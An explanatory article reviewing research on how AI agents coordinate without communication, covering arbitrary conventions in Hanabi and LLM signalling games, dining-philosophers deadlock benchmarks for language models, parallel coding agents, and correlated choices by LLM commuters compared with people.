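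In the pet game, Bob expects to earn zero on average by guessing from the light, so he would end the game for 0.5. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game herself, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. An agent that learned the best reply to a random partner would end the game at once, because a random Bob might guess wrong even when he can see the pet.

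Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given $\pi_0$ and a given amount of randomness in the agent's choices, this procedure yields only one policy. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same policy. Developers can then repeat the procedure with $\pi_1$ as the assumed past policy. A level 2 agent expects its partner to have given useful hints, and higher levels add further inferences. Repeating the procedure brings conventions back, but in an order that every run should reproduce.

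The table shows average two-player Hanabi scores. The last column pairs each agent with a program trained to imitate people's games. (The SAD agents used different network designs, so their row is only roughly comparable.)

| Training | With itself | With separately trained partners | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
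| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scored nearly 21 points without conventions. With separately trained partners, it did slightly worse than Other-Play, but it did much better with a partner that imitated people. Other-Play agents had mostly converged on a shared style based on number hints, which helped them only with each other.

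Off-belief learning assumes that players take turns. In a game with a single simultaneous move, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in order and hiding the first move from the second player. This makes the answer unique, but it doesn't solve the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, which makes every 1.0 lever look equally good and the 0.9 lever slightly worse. The pair therefore chooses among the nine 1.0 levers and again earns about 0.11 on average.

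### Language models invent codes from the rules alone

An LLM agent can play a game like this by reading the rules, without training on it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested whether such agents avoid arbitrary codes in nine small tasks involving signalling, choosing matching levers and moving through shared spaces. "Text agents" chose each move from a text description, while "code agents" wrote a program in advance for both roles. The agents' prompts included an explanation of cross-play and a request for policies that would score well in it.

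In the pet game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that neither code was inherently better, then reasoned that "light on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "light on" naturally meant dog, because turning on a light seemed like an active warning. GPT-5.2 didn't consider ending the game for 0.5.

The code agents had the same trouble. The table gives their average scores in the pet game, where removing the barrier guarantees a score of 5. The last column is for agents whose prompts included a remedy described below.

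| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models | Different models, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 | 3.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 | 4.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 | 4.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 | 4.72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 | 4.44 |

Each model wrote only six programs, so some of these averages are very uncertain. The drop from the first column to the third is still large for every model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were the most consistent with their own programs and did worst with other models' programs.

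Many programs used alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" and "off" before "on", but the agents didn't apply it consistently. Some put "on" first and paired it with the cat, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which paired the cat with "off". Reading the rules in German would also reverse the order of the animals, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made it do worse. It removed the barrier in only about 5% of trials, down from about 75% without this information. It turned the light on regardless of which pet it saw, so even a copy could not have learned anything from the signal.

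Greater capability did not reliably help either. The small Qwen3-14B usually removed the barrier, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 never removed the barrier at its low reasoning setting but did so 74% of the time at its high setting. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at its high setting.

Names can help agents coordinate when every agent uses them in the same way. In one card-signalling game, two codes were equally good and one of them followed alphabetical order. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, more than the 8 points available from a safe option. In a slightly different version, only the code that reversed alphabetical order could always earn 10, and the average fell to 6.48. In another game, two agents could succeed by both choosing a lever that paid 1.01 or both choosing one marked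 with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher prize, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs.

The proposed remedy is a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of principles that developers agree on and put in every agent's prompt. The hand-written version includes an instruction to reject any plan that depends on a signalling code or a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. When four models played the pet game as text agents with this version in their prompts, all sixteen pairings scored exactly 5. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games did not produce the same result.

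Giving agents the definition can lower their scores. In a ten-round signalling game, agents had time to establish a code and then benefit from it. Grok 4.1 Fast, paired with a copy of itself, averaged 95.8 points without the definition and 50 with it, because with the definition it took the safe option in every round. The definition also lowered cross-model scores from 9.53 to 7.10 in the card game where alphabetical order had worked. Off-belief learning would have a similar weakness in the ten-round game, since an agent that treats its partner's past signals as random can't learn a code from them.

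An automated search produced a shorter definition, which favours actions that make sense under several interpretations. It did better than the hand-written one for Grok 4.1 Fast, but neither improved text agents' scores in a reduced form of Hanabi. As with Other-Play, the developers have to agree on something beforehand. I think this is realistic for a few large companies, but much harder for everyone who might deploy an agent.

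### Cooking with people

Developers can't make a person adopt a definition or a training method. As Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) recount in *The Convention Gap*, Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that self-play agents fail with people in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. The cooks have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way, and there are often several equally good ways to do both.

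In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect of an unfamiliar partner varies with the kitchen layout. In Coordination Ring, standard self-play agents scored 287 with themselves and 41 with separately trained partners, or roughly fourteen soups versus two at 20 points each. In Asymmetric Advantages, they scored 500 and 499, which suggests that agents have little need for conventions in that layout.

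One training method gives an agent more varied practice partners by penalising those partners for entering certain states, such as standing at a particular spot, so they have to find other ways to make soup. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, without knowing which states are penalised. In Coordination Ring, the main agent scored 333 when paired with itself and 316 with separately trained partners.

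State blocking helped even more in a task where four agents had to cover four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and separately trained self-play agents tended to choose different ones. These agents scored 990 with the partners they trained with and 77 with partners trained separately. Agents trained with state blocking scored 982 and 957.

Forty people then played 60-second rounds of Overcooked with agents from seven training methods, without knowing which was which. The state-blocking agents scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions per delivery and received the best ratings for smooth teamwork. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to differences in the players' experience. They tuned the method separately for each kitchen, so the study doesn't show how well it would do in a kitchen it wasn't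 tuned for.

### Measuring what people read into a hint

A drop in cross-play reveals that partners relied on different conventions, but not what the conventions were. Fukushima and colleagues developed a more direct measure for Hanabi. Before each play, they compute the exact chance that the card will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Suppose a card could be any of eight equally likely cards, three of which would fit on the table. Its literal chance of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is

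$$\text{gap} = \text{average literal chance of failure} - \text{actual failure rate}.$$

The gap was 26.2 percentage points when people played with people and 16.4 points when people played with AI partners. Human pairs weren't just picking their safest cards. The cards they played failed 5.3% of the time, while the cards with the lowest literal chance of failure would have failed 15.6% of the time.

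People took similar literal risks with three AI agents, but failed on 14.4% of plays with the best partner and 34.4% with the worst. The worst partner gave informative hints without reasoning about intent, while the other two chose hints to prompt particular actions. People were able to use the intent behind a hint when there was one.

A positive gap doesn't prove that two players share a convention, because the gap will also be positive if a partner simply tends to hint at playable cards. The gap for AI pairs was −0.6 points, but these were simple rule-based programs that mostly played cards certain to succeed, which left almost nothing to measure. For off-belief learning agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

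A follow-up by Fukushima and Puphal (2026), *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, compared those agents with people in more detail. Level 5 averaged 24.16 points per game, compared with 18.52 in the human games, but people exceeded the literal prediction by a larger margin. The difference came mainly from indirect hints, where a player responds to a hint about one card by playing another. When the hint named a colour, people exceeded the literal prediction by 61.3 points on such plays, compared with 13.7 for level 5.

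Indirect hints preceded only about 4% of human plays, so an agent could miss them and still score well with agents like itself. The human players also came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so an agent that learned those conventions might still confuse a casual player.

### Learning a partner's convention during play

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, argue that Other-Play is unrealistic for human partners, because people often settle on conventions shaped by their own history even when a neutral option exists. They instead train agents to discover which conventions a partner can follow. Some practice partners follow one fixed convention, while others can adapt to several but not all. The agent has to try a better convention, see whether its partner follows, and give way if it doesn't. It outperformed earlier methods with simulated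 partners that could follow more than one convention. This approach requires an interaction long enough for the agent to experiment, and a setting where its mistakes do little harm.

Adapting to a person may be harder, as *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* found with GPT-5. One partner described an abstract figure made of geometric shapes (a tangram), and the other tried to pick it out from a set of ten. They swapped roles each turn and played 50 rounds, so every figure came up five times. Partners could exchange descriptions and saw whether each choice was right, but they did not negotiate what to call the figures, so any agreement had to emerge from use.

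Human pairs improved from 81% correct to 93%, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies started at 56% and reached 99%, but still used 56 words per description. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

When describing figures, people mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", whereas GPT-5 tended to describe the shapes. GPT-5 reused wording from successful descriptions more than from unsuccessful ones when its partner was a copy of itself, but not when its partner was a person.

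A second experiment prompted GPT-5 to use short analogies. Its messages became about as short as people's, and it began to reuse successful wording. Accuracy improved somewhat but remained well below that of human pairs, even though 59% of players now thought their partner was human. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well together. Brevity and style therefore can't explain the whole difference, and the rest may arise because people and the model interpret the same figure differently. The study tested one model at a low reasoning setting, so a newer model might adapt better.

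### What a deployer cannot learn from a self-play score

In self-play, an agent's partner shares all its habits, so a high score could reflect a robust strategy or conventions that only its copies share. Comparing self-play scores between tasks doesn't show which. Kang and colleagues' standard agents scored higher in self-play in one kitchen, Coordination Ring (287), than in another, Cramped Room (253). With separately trained partners, they scored 41 in Coordination Ring and 187 in Cramped Room. Someone using self-play scores to decide where to deploy them would have chosen Coordination Ring, where they did worse with unfamiliar partners.

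Cross-play scores can also mislead if the partners are too similar. For the 2020 Other-Play study, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two agents. The self-play agent averaged 23.99 points with itself and 20.99 with agents whose training differed only in its random seed, but only 9.15 with people. Of its games with people, 85% ended early because the team had made too many mistakes. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people, and 45% of those games ended early.

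The same concern applies when a company updates its own agents. If it retrains a model and replaces only half of a fleet, the old and new versions have never trained together, even though their self-play scores may be identical.

A deployer also can't tell from an average score how often agents fail. In one of the LLM card games, a cautious pair can earn 8 points every time, while a pair with a risky code might average the same 8 by earning 10 points in 80% of games and nothing in the rest. For two vehicles or two medical systems, the failures in that other 20% matter more than the average, so a deployer needs the failure rate with each kind of partner the agent will meet.

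## Deadlock: identical agents that must take turns or divide the work

Copies of one agent share all their conventions, so they avoid the misunderstandings that arise between strangers, but they have trouble when one has to act while another waits. Suppose two identical delivery robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. They collide if both follow the rule "go when the doorway is empty", and they both wait if the rule is "let the other go first". A deterministic rule (one with no random element) always produces the same action in the same situation, so one robot can go first only if something makes the two differ. Computer scientists call introducing such a difference symmetry breaking.

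Without it, agents can end up in a deadlock, a state in which each agent waits for something another holds, so none can proceed.

### Five philosophers and five forks

The classic example is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra first set as an exam question in 1965. In *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, he describes five philosophers at a round table who alternate between thinking and eating. One fork lies between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. Each fork stands for something that only one program can use at a time, such as a file or a printer.

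Philosophers 0 to 4 share forks 0 to 4. Philosopher 0 has fork 0 on the left and fork 1 on the right, philosopher 1 has forks 1 and 2, and so on to philosopher 4, who has fork 4 on the left and fork 0 on the right. They all follow the same rule, which is to pick up the left fork, then the right fork, eat, and then put both down.

1. All five get hungry at the same moment, when every fork is free.
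2. Each picks up the left fork, which leaves no forks on the table.
3. Each reaches for the right fork. Philosopher 0 needs fork 1, which philosopher 1 holds. Philosopher 1 needs fork 2, which philosopher 2 holds. The circle closes with philosopher 4, who needs the fork that philosopher 0 holds.
4. Each waits for a neighbour to finish eating, but nobody can start.

Giving way doesn't help if everyone does it at the same time. Suppose the rule also requires a philosopher who can't get the right fork to put the left one down and try again a second later. All five then keep picking up and putting down their left forks in unison forever. Dijkstra called a similar standoff between two programs "After you"-"After you" blocking.

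### Breaking the circle without messages

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee that someone eats if the dining philosophers are identical, start in the same state and have no central coordinator or direct communication. In their proof, each philosopher takes one small action in turn around the table, and then the round repeats. If the philosophers' situations match at the start of a round, they match again at the end. Nobody can be eating at that point, because then all five would be eating, which would take ten forks, and the table has only five.

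One solution is to number the forks. In Dijkstra's *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*, every agent takes the resources it needs in increasing order. Philosophers 0 to 3 still start with their left forks, but philosopher 4 now starts with fork 0, on the right. When all five reach at once, philosophers 0 and 4 both want fork 0. If philosopher 0 gets it, philosopher 4 waits without picking up fork 4, so philosopher 3 can take it, eat, and free fork 3 for philosopher 2.

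The same argument works for any finite number of agents. If an agent is waiting for fork $p$, whoever holds $p$ is either eating or waiting for a fork with a higher number. The holder of that fork is either eating or waiting for a still higher one. The numbers keep rising, so the chain can't return to its start and must end with an agent who can eat.

At this table, the trick means that one philosopher reaches right first while the other four reach left. Dijkstra considered it ugly because the numbering is arbitrary. The numbering is also a convention that all the agents have to share, and agents from different companies might not.

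Lehmann and Rabin instead let each philosopher flip a coin to choose which fork to pick up first. If the other fork isn't free, the philosopher puts the first one down and flips again. They proved that deadlock then has probability zero, even if an adversary who knows all the past coin flips decides who acts next. This guarantees only that someone will eat, so one philosopher could still starve while the others eat.

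### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) seated five copies of a language model at this table. On each turn, a copy could grab the left or right fork, release its forks, or wait. A copy that held both forks ate automatically and then released them. Episodes lasted up to 30 turns. The prompt named the dining philosophers problem and told the agents to avoid deadlock, but it described the forks only as "left" and "right".

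The table shows how often the agents deadlocked without messages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Player | Episodes per setting | All act at once | Act one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
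| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

Random players had the lowest rate when everyone acted at once, which makes sense because they don't stay in step with each other. The samples are too small to rank most of the models, and GPT-5.2's interval overlaps the one for random play. All five models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

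A model with a low deadlock rate also doesn't necessarily get the most done. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok all produced about 0.45 meals per turn, compared with 0.30 for random play. The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as every agent holds exactly one fork, even though an agent could still release its fork on the next turn.

Acting one after another solved the problem for three of the five models, because each agent could see what the previous one had done. Claude did no better than before. Waiting made up about 36% of its actions in deadlocked episodes, compared with 11% for Gemini in episodes without deadlock. Most of Claude's failures were timeouts in which agents alternated between waiting and failing to grab a fork. Grok showed a milder version of the same pattern.

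Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried different prompts on Gemini, with 20 episodes for each. In one, they told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered philosophers to take the left. They call this resource ordering, although it assigns directions to seats instead of numbering the forks. It works because the philosophers deadlock only if all five hold the fork on the same side. Deadlock fell from 90% to 0% (interval 0–16.1), and every episode produced 22 meals, but the philosophers shared meals less evenly than under any other prompt.

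A prompt suggesting that agents sometimes wait a turn or two also brought deadlock to 0%, but with only about eight meals per episode. A "theory-of-mind" prompt, which told agents to predict what their neighbours would do, reduced deadlock to 5% (0.9–23.6). That prompt also advised agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, so prediction may not account for the whole reduction. Remembering the last three or five turns made no detectable difference, but three rounds of messages before acting eliminated deadlock.

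With ten agents instead of five, deadlock fell to 10% (3.5–25.6) for Gemini and 16.7% (7.3–33.6) for Llama. Deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork at the same time, which is less likely by chance in a larger group. Random players deadlocked about 60% of the time with three players, 13.3% with five and never in 30 episodes with ten. Agents that all followed the "left fork first" rule would deadlock at any of these sizes, so a larger group only helps if its members' choices vary.

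### Why predicting a copy is not enough

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more directly. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, had ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls. In the "competitive" version, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it. In the "cooperative" version, both had to choose it at the same time.

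With the model's sampling randomness turned off, the pair never completed the competitive version, even when the prompts called one agent the Leader and the other the Follower. The titles didn't determine which balls the leader should take, so both agents chose the same ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

Randomness helps, but only up to a point. If two agents choose independently and each picks target $k$ with probability $p_k$, they collide with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. This is at least $1/K$ when there are $K$ targets, so with eight targets they avoid each other at most 7/8 of the time. To finish in four steps, they must avoid each other with eight, six, four and then two targets left. The chance of this is at most

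$$\frac{7}{8} \times \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.27.$$

This limit applies to any model, however capable, if both copies draw from the same distribution at every step.

In the main experiment, which restored some randomness, agents that only reasoned about the scene completed 40.7% of competitive episodes, while agents that predicted their partner's move completed 72.7%. But prediction lowered success in the cooperative version from 96.7% to 86.7%. The predictions were over 90% accurate when the agents had to match, but only about 30% accurate when they had to differ. An agent may choose the blue ball because it expects its partner to take the red one, while its partner makes the same prediction and also chooses blue.

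Yuan and colleagues had more success with a prompt that told each agent to divide the work for the whole team, then take the part assigned to its title. For example, both agents might list the balls from left to right and give the first to the Leader and the second to the Follower. Success rose to 99.3% in the competitive version and 100% in the cooperative one. The prompt told agents to use a standard order, so it supplied part of the convention they needed.

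More capable models can sometimes find a tie-breaker themselves. In Sinishaw and colleagues' games, several small models scored below −0.5 when copies had to choose different actions, on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two copies that choose between two actions with the same probabilities would differ at most half the time, so something must have distinguished the GPT copies, possibly their positions as Player 1 and Player 2.

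Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) observed models discovering such rules during play in *LoopBench*. They arranged 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring. Each agent chose one of two colours and tried to differ from its neighbours, whose past colours it could see, but the agents couldn't send messages. If all of them start with the same colour and switch together, they still match. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, stayed stuck in this loop. OpenAI's o3 escaped after some agents wrote themselves a note to wait a turn before switching.

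In a smaller trial with three agents, GPT-5.1 went further and proposed that the agent with the smallest ID number should switch while the others stayed put, which is the same kind of solution as numbering the forks. Parsaee and colleagues ran each main setting only five times, but their results and the GPT-5.6 scores are evidence against Hasan and BusiReddyGari's conclusion that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. A good protocol can keep a weak model from deadlocking, but a stronger model may be able to invent its own if the agents have ID numbers or something else to tell them apart.

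### Taking different roles in a group

People often solve this kind of problem by taking on different roles. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with records of people playing a number game. The players in a group can't communicate. In each of up to 15 rounds, every player picks a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn only whether their total was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much.

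Suppose three players' numbers add up to 30 more than the target. If each subtracts 30, the total ends up 60 too low. If each then adds 60, it ends up 120 too high. They would hit the target if each subtracted 10, or if one subtracted 30 and the other two kept their numbers.

In games where players were told the size of the error, 4% of human players in small groups kept the same number throughout, rising to 12% in medium groups and 19% in the largest groups, which had 10 to 17 players. No language model did this. The models also tended to overcorrect. On average, groups of models corrected about 139% of the error at each step, compared with about 77% for human groups.

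The best models came close to human performance. In games that told players how far off their total was, DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning needed 5.4 rounds in small groups and 8.1 in medium ones, compared with 4.3 and 8.7 for people. Llama 3.3 nearly always ran out of rounds in medium and large groups with this feedback, though it did better when players learned only whether their total was too high or too low. People improved over successive games, while most models did not.

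Making the agents different wasn't enough to solve the problem. Groups that mixed three model families did worse than people at every group size when they knew how large the error was, and they usually ran out of rounds. Prompting agents to develop consistent roles slowed small groups in five of six comparisons. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better. At the dining table, Claude waited too much, whereas these models changed their numbers too often. In both cases, the group needed some members to act while others held still.

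### Agents sharing files, locks and equipment

A software project at Anthropic ran into the same problem outside a game. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes 16 copies of Claude writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file in a shared folder. If two tried to claim the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another.

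This worked while there were many separate tasks. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one large task, and the agents all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 of them was no help. Carlini solved the problem by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that the agents found different bugs in the files that remained. Like the philosophers' coin flips, the random selection led identical agents to act differently.

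Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had more trouble with locks, which stop two programs from changing the same thing at once. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes how agents of equal status used a lock when claiming tasks in a shared file. Some held it too long or failed to release it, and some crashed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor replaced the locks, which made the system more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks. Cursor solved most of the problems by dividing the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out.

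In both cases the agents could read shared files, so neither was a pure test of coordination without communication. Neither account describes agents waiting on each other in a circle, as at the dining table. Such a circle forms only if agents hold one thing while waiting for another, so a system where each agent claims only one task at a time largely avoids it. The toy results therefore seem more informative about duplicated work than about how often deployed agents will deadlock.

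The benchmark also makes agents act at the same moment, while real agents usually start and finish at different times. The difference in timing often breaks the tie, unless a shared schedule or a power cut makes them all restart together.

Ordering the resources remains a good safeguard when agents know in advance what they will need. But a coding agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a file earlier in the order, and then have to release its later files and start again. Agents can usually do this with files, but a robot in a narrow warehouse aisle can't release the space it occupies unless it has somewhere else to go.

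## When agents respond alike and crowd the same option

When two robots meet at a doorway, one has to wait while the other goes. Larger groups often face a looser version of this problem, in which only the number of agents choosing each option matters. If fifty drivers share two equally good roads, any 25 can take one road while the rest take the other. They would come close to an even split on most mornings if each flipped a coin, but the task becomes hard when their choices aren't independent.

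Agents that run on the same model tend to apply the same rule, and agents that read the same traffic report apply it to the same input, so choices they make separately can still be linked. Suppose the report names one of two roads each morning, each road half the time, and every agent has a 96% chance of avoiding the named road. Each agent's own record then looks like coin flips, but any two agents take the same road on 0.96² + 0.04² = 92% of mornings, compared with 50% for real coin flips. Their choices are correlated, meaning they agree more often than independent choices made at the same rates would. No agent has influenced another, and someone who checked the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong.

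### The bar problem and the minority game

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the classic example in 1994. In it, 100 people would each enjoy going to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on Thursday night, but only if no more than 60 of them go, and they all have to decide at the same time. If they all predict attendance in the same way, they will be wrong, because all 100 will go when they expect a quiet night and nobody will go when they expect a crowded one.

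In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem into the minority game. An odd number of players choose between two sides, and the players on the less popular side win. With 101 players, at most 50 can win, and if they all reason alike and choose the same side, none do. Challet and Zhang showed that even simple agents can keep attendance close to capacity if their strategies are varied and uncorrelated, as Mori and Johnson (2026) recount in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*.

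Mori and Johnson also give a formula for the damage that correlation does. If $N$ agents each choose an option with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always agree), then the number $A$ who choose the option has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

Because of the factor $N-1$, a correlation too small to notice between two agents can matter a great deal among many. A correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 1.1 with two agents and by 5.9 with fifty.

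### Fifty commuters and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, put fifty LLM agents on two identical roads. A road that carries $n$ of the $N$ commuters takes

$$20 + \frac{80n}{N} \text{ minutes.}$$

The trip takes 60 minutes if the 50 agents split evenly between the two roads and 100 if they all take the same one. If each agent chose by an independent coin flip, the trip would average 60.8 minutes, because the split is rarely exactly even. By the variance formula, a correlation of 0.1 between agents' choices would raise the average to about 64.7 minutes.

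Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning turned off. The prompt listed the roads the agent had taken and its travel times over the previous five days, and included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. Ezaki and colleagues varied the traffic report and ran each version ten times, for 60 rounds each time.

| Daily report | Average travel time (median run) | Typical pattern |
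|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost everyone changes roads every morning |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Smaller swings between the roads |
| Tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 minutes | About 96% of agents stay on one road |

The warning was a single sentence: many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. The agents therefore stayed where they were, which left the recommended road nearly empty, so the next day's tip recommended it again. When Ezaki and colleagues extended the ten runs to 100 rounds, all ten stayed in this pattern.

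Suppose 47 agents are on one road and three are on the other. Each of the 47 takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one of them joined the three on the other road, it would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. The split is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

The agents did not correct the mistake with experience. In runs with 20 agents, the average chance that an agent switched roads was 3% after a slow trip and 100% after a fast one, so the few that found the empty road went back to the crowded one. Showing the agents yesterday's travel times along with the warning shortened the average trip only slightly, from 95 minutes to 86.

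In one of the runs, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. If these reasons are accurate, each agent expected the others to follow the tip, so hardly any followed it. An agent that ignored the other drivers and took the tip would have had a fast commute.

Warning five or ten agents in a group of 20 worked better than warning all or none. When the rest saw yesterday's travel times, the average travel time was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with everyone warned. Agents that saw the times tended to choose the emptier road and warned agents avoided it, so a few warned agents offset the others' bias.

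### How far the result carries to other models

The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash more likely to avoid the recommended road, but it added only about 3 minutes to Haiku's average trip and about 5 to Gemini's. Neither model settled on a single road. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes with reasoning turned on, compared with about 92 in matching runs without it.

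Reasoning does not always solve the problem. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, locked onto one road in all ten of its runs at its default reasoning setting. It averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone, which suggests that its agents tried to anticipate the other drivers even without the warning. The prompt told every agent to consider the other drivers' reactions, which may have encouraged this. A developer could not have predicted these results from how capable the models are.

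The format of shared information can matter as much as its content. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle read a description of the others' relative positions, then moved forward, moved back or stayed put. Every matched group of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse at the stronger of two interaction settings. Replacing a table with a chart could therefore synchronize one company's agents and make another's fall out of sync.

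### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the road game in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 when they saw the tip and warning. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

The people responded to the warning differently. On average they took the recommended road 51% of the time, but some nearly always took it and others nearly always avoided it. Only 11 of 120 people took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 98 of 100 agents. Human groups may have stayed balanced because their members' habits differed, although the experiment did not isolate this cause.

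A further 240 people then shared the roads with agents, and everyone saw the tip and warning. There were eight groups of each type.

| Group of 20 | Whole group | Human seats | Agent seats | People's rate of following the tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 65% |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 83% |
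| 5 people, 15 agents | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 91% |

The people adapted to the agents, which kept the roads balanced as long as there were enough people to fill the road the agents avoided. With fifteen agents and five people, there were too few. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents' trips take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, which is close to what happened. The people could not have made the agents' trips any shorter.

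Participants knew that some players were AI agents but not how many. When the true share was 25%, 50% and 75%, they estimated it at 63%, 67% and 69%, so they had adapted without a good idea of how many agents they were playing with.

In the groups of ten people and ten agents, the average trip took 61.9 minutes, which looks almost ideal, but the agents' trips took over 9 minutes longer than the people's. If the agents had been commuting on behalf of clients, the clients would have done better to choose for themselves. Ezaki and colleagues raise this as a possibility, not as a finding about real deployments. They filled the groups that had more people before the others, so group type was partly tied to recruitment order.

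### Trying to act at random

Agents that respond alike might avoid crowding the same option by choosing at random. In a study from October 2026, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari), each agent in a group of four decided whether to participate in a task. Their shared goal was to bring the participating fraction $f$ close to one third, and the loss was $(f - 1/3)^2$. The agents could not communicate. The main prompt contained no instruction to choose at random, but independent random choices are a useful reference point.

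If each agent participates independently with probability 1/3, the average fraction is on target and the expected loss is just the variance of $f$:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{18} \approx 0.056.$$

Now suppose the agents are perfectly correlated. All four participate a third of the time, for a loss of $(1 - 1/3)^2 = 4/9$. The rest of the time nobody does, for a loss of $(0 - 1/3)^2 = 1/9$. The expected loss is

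$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{4}{9} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{6}{27} \approx 0.222.$$

Each agent participates a third of the time in both cases, but correlation makes the expected loss four times as large.

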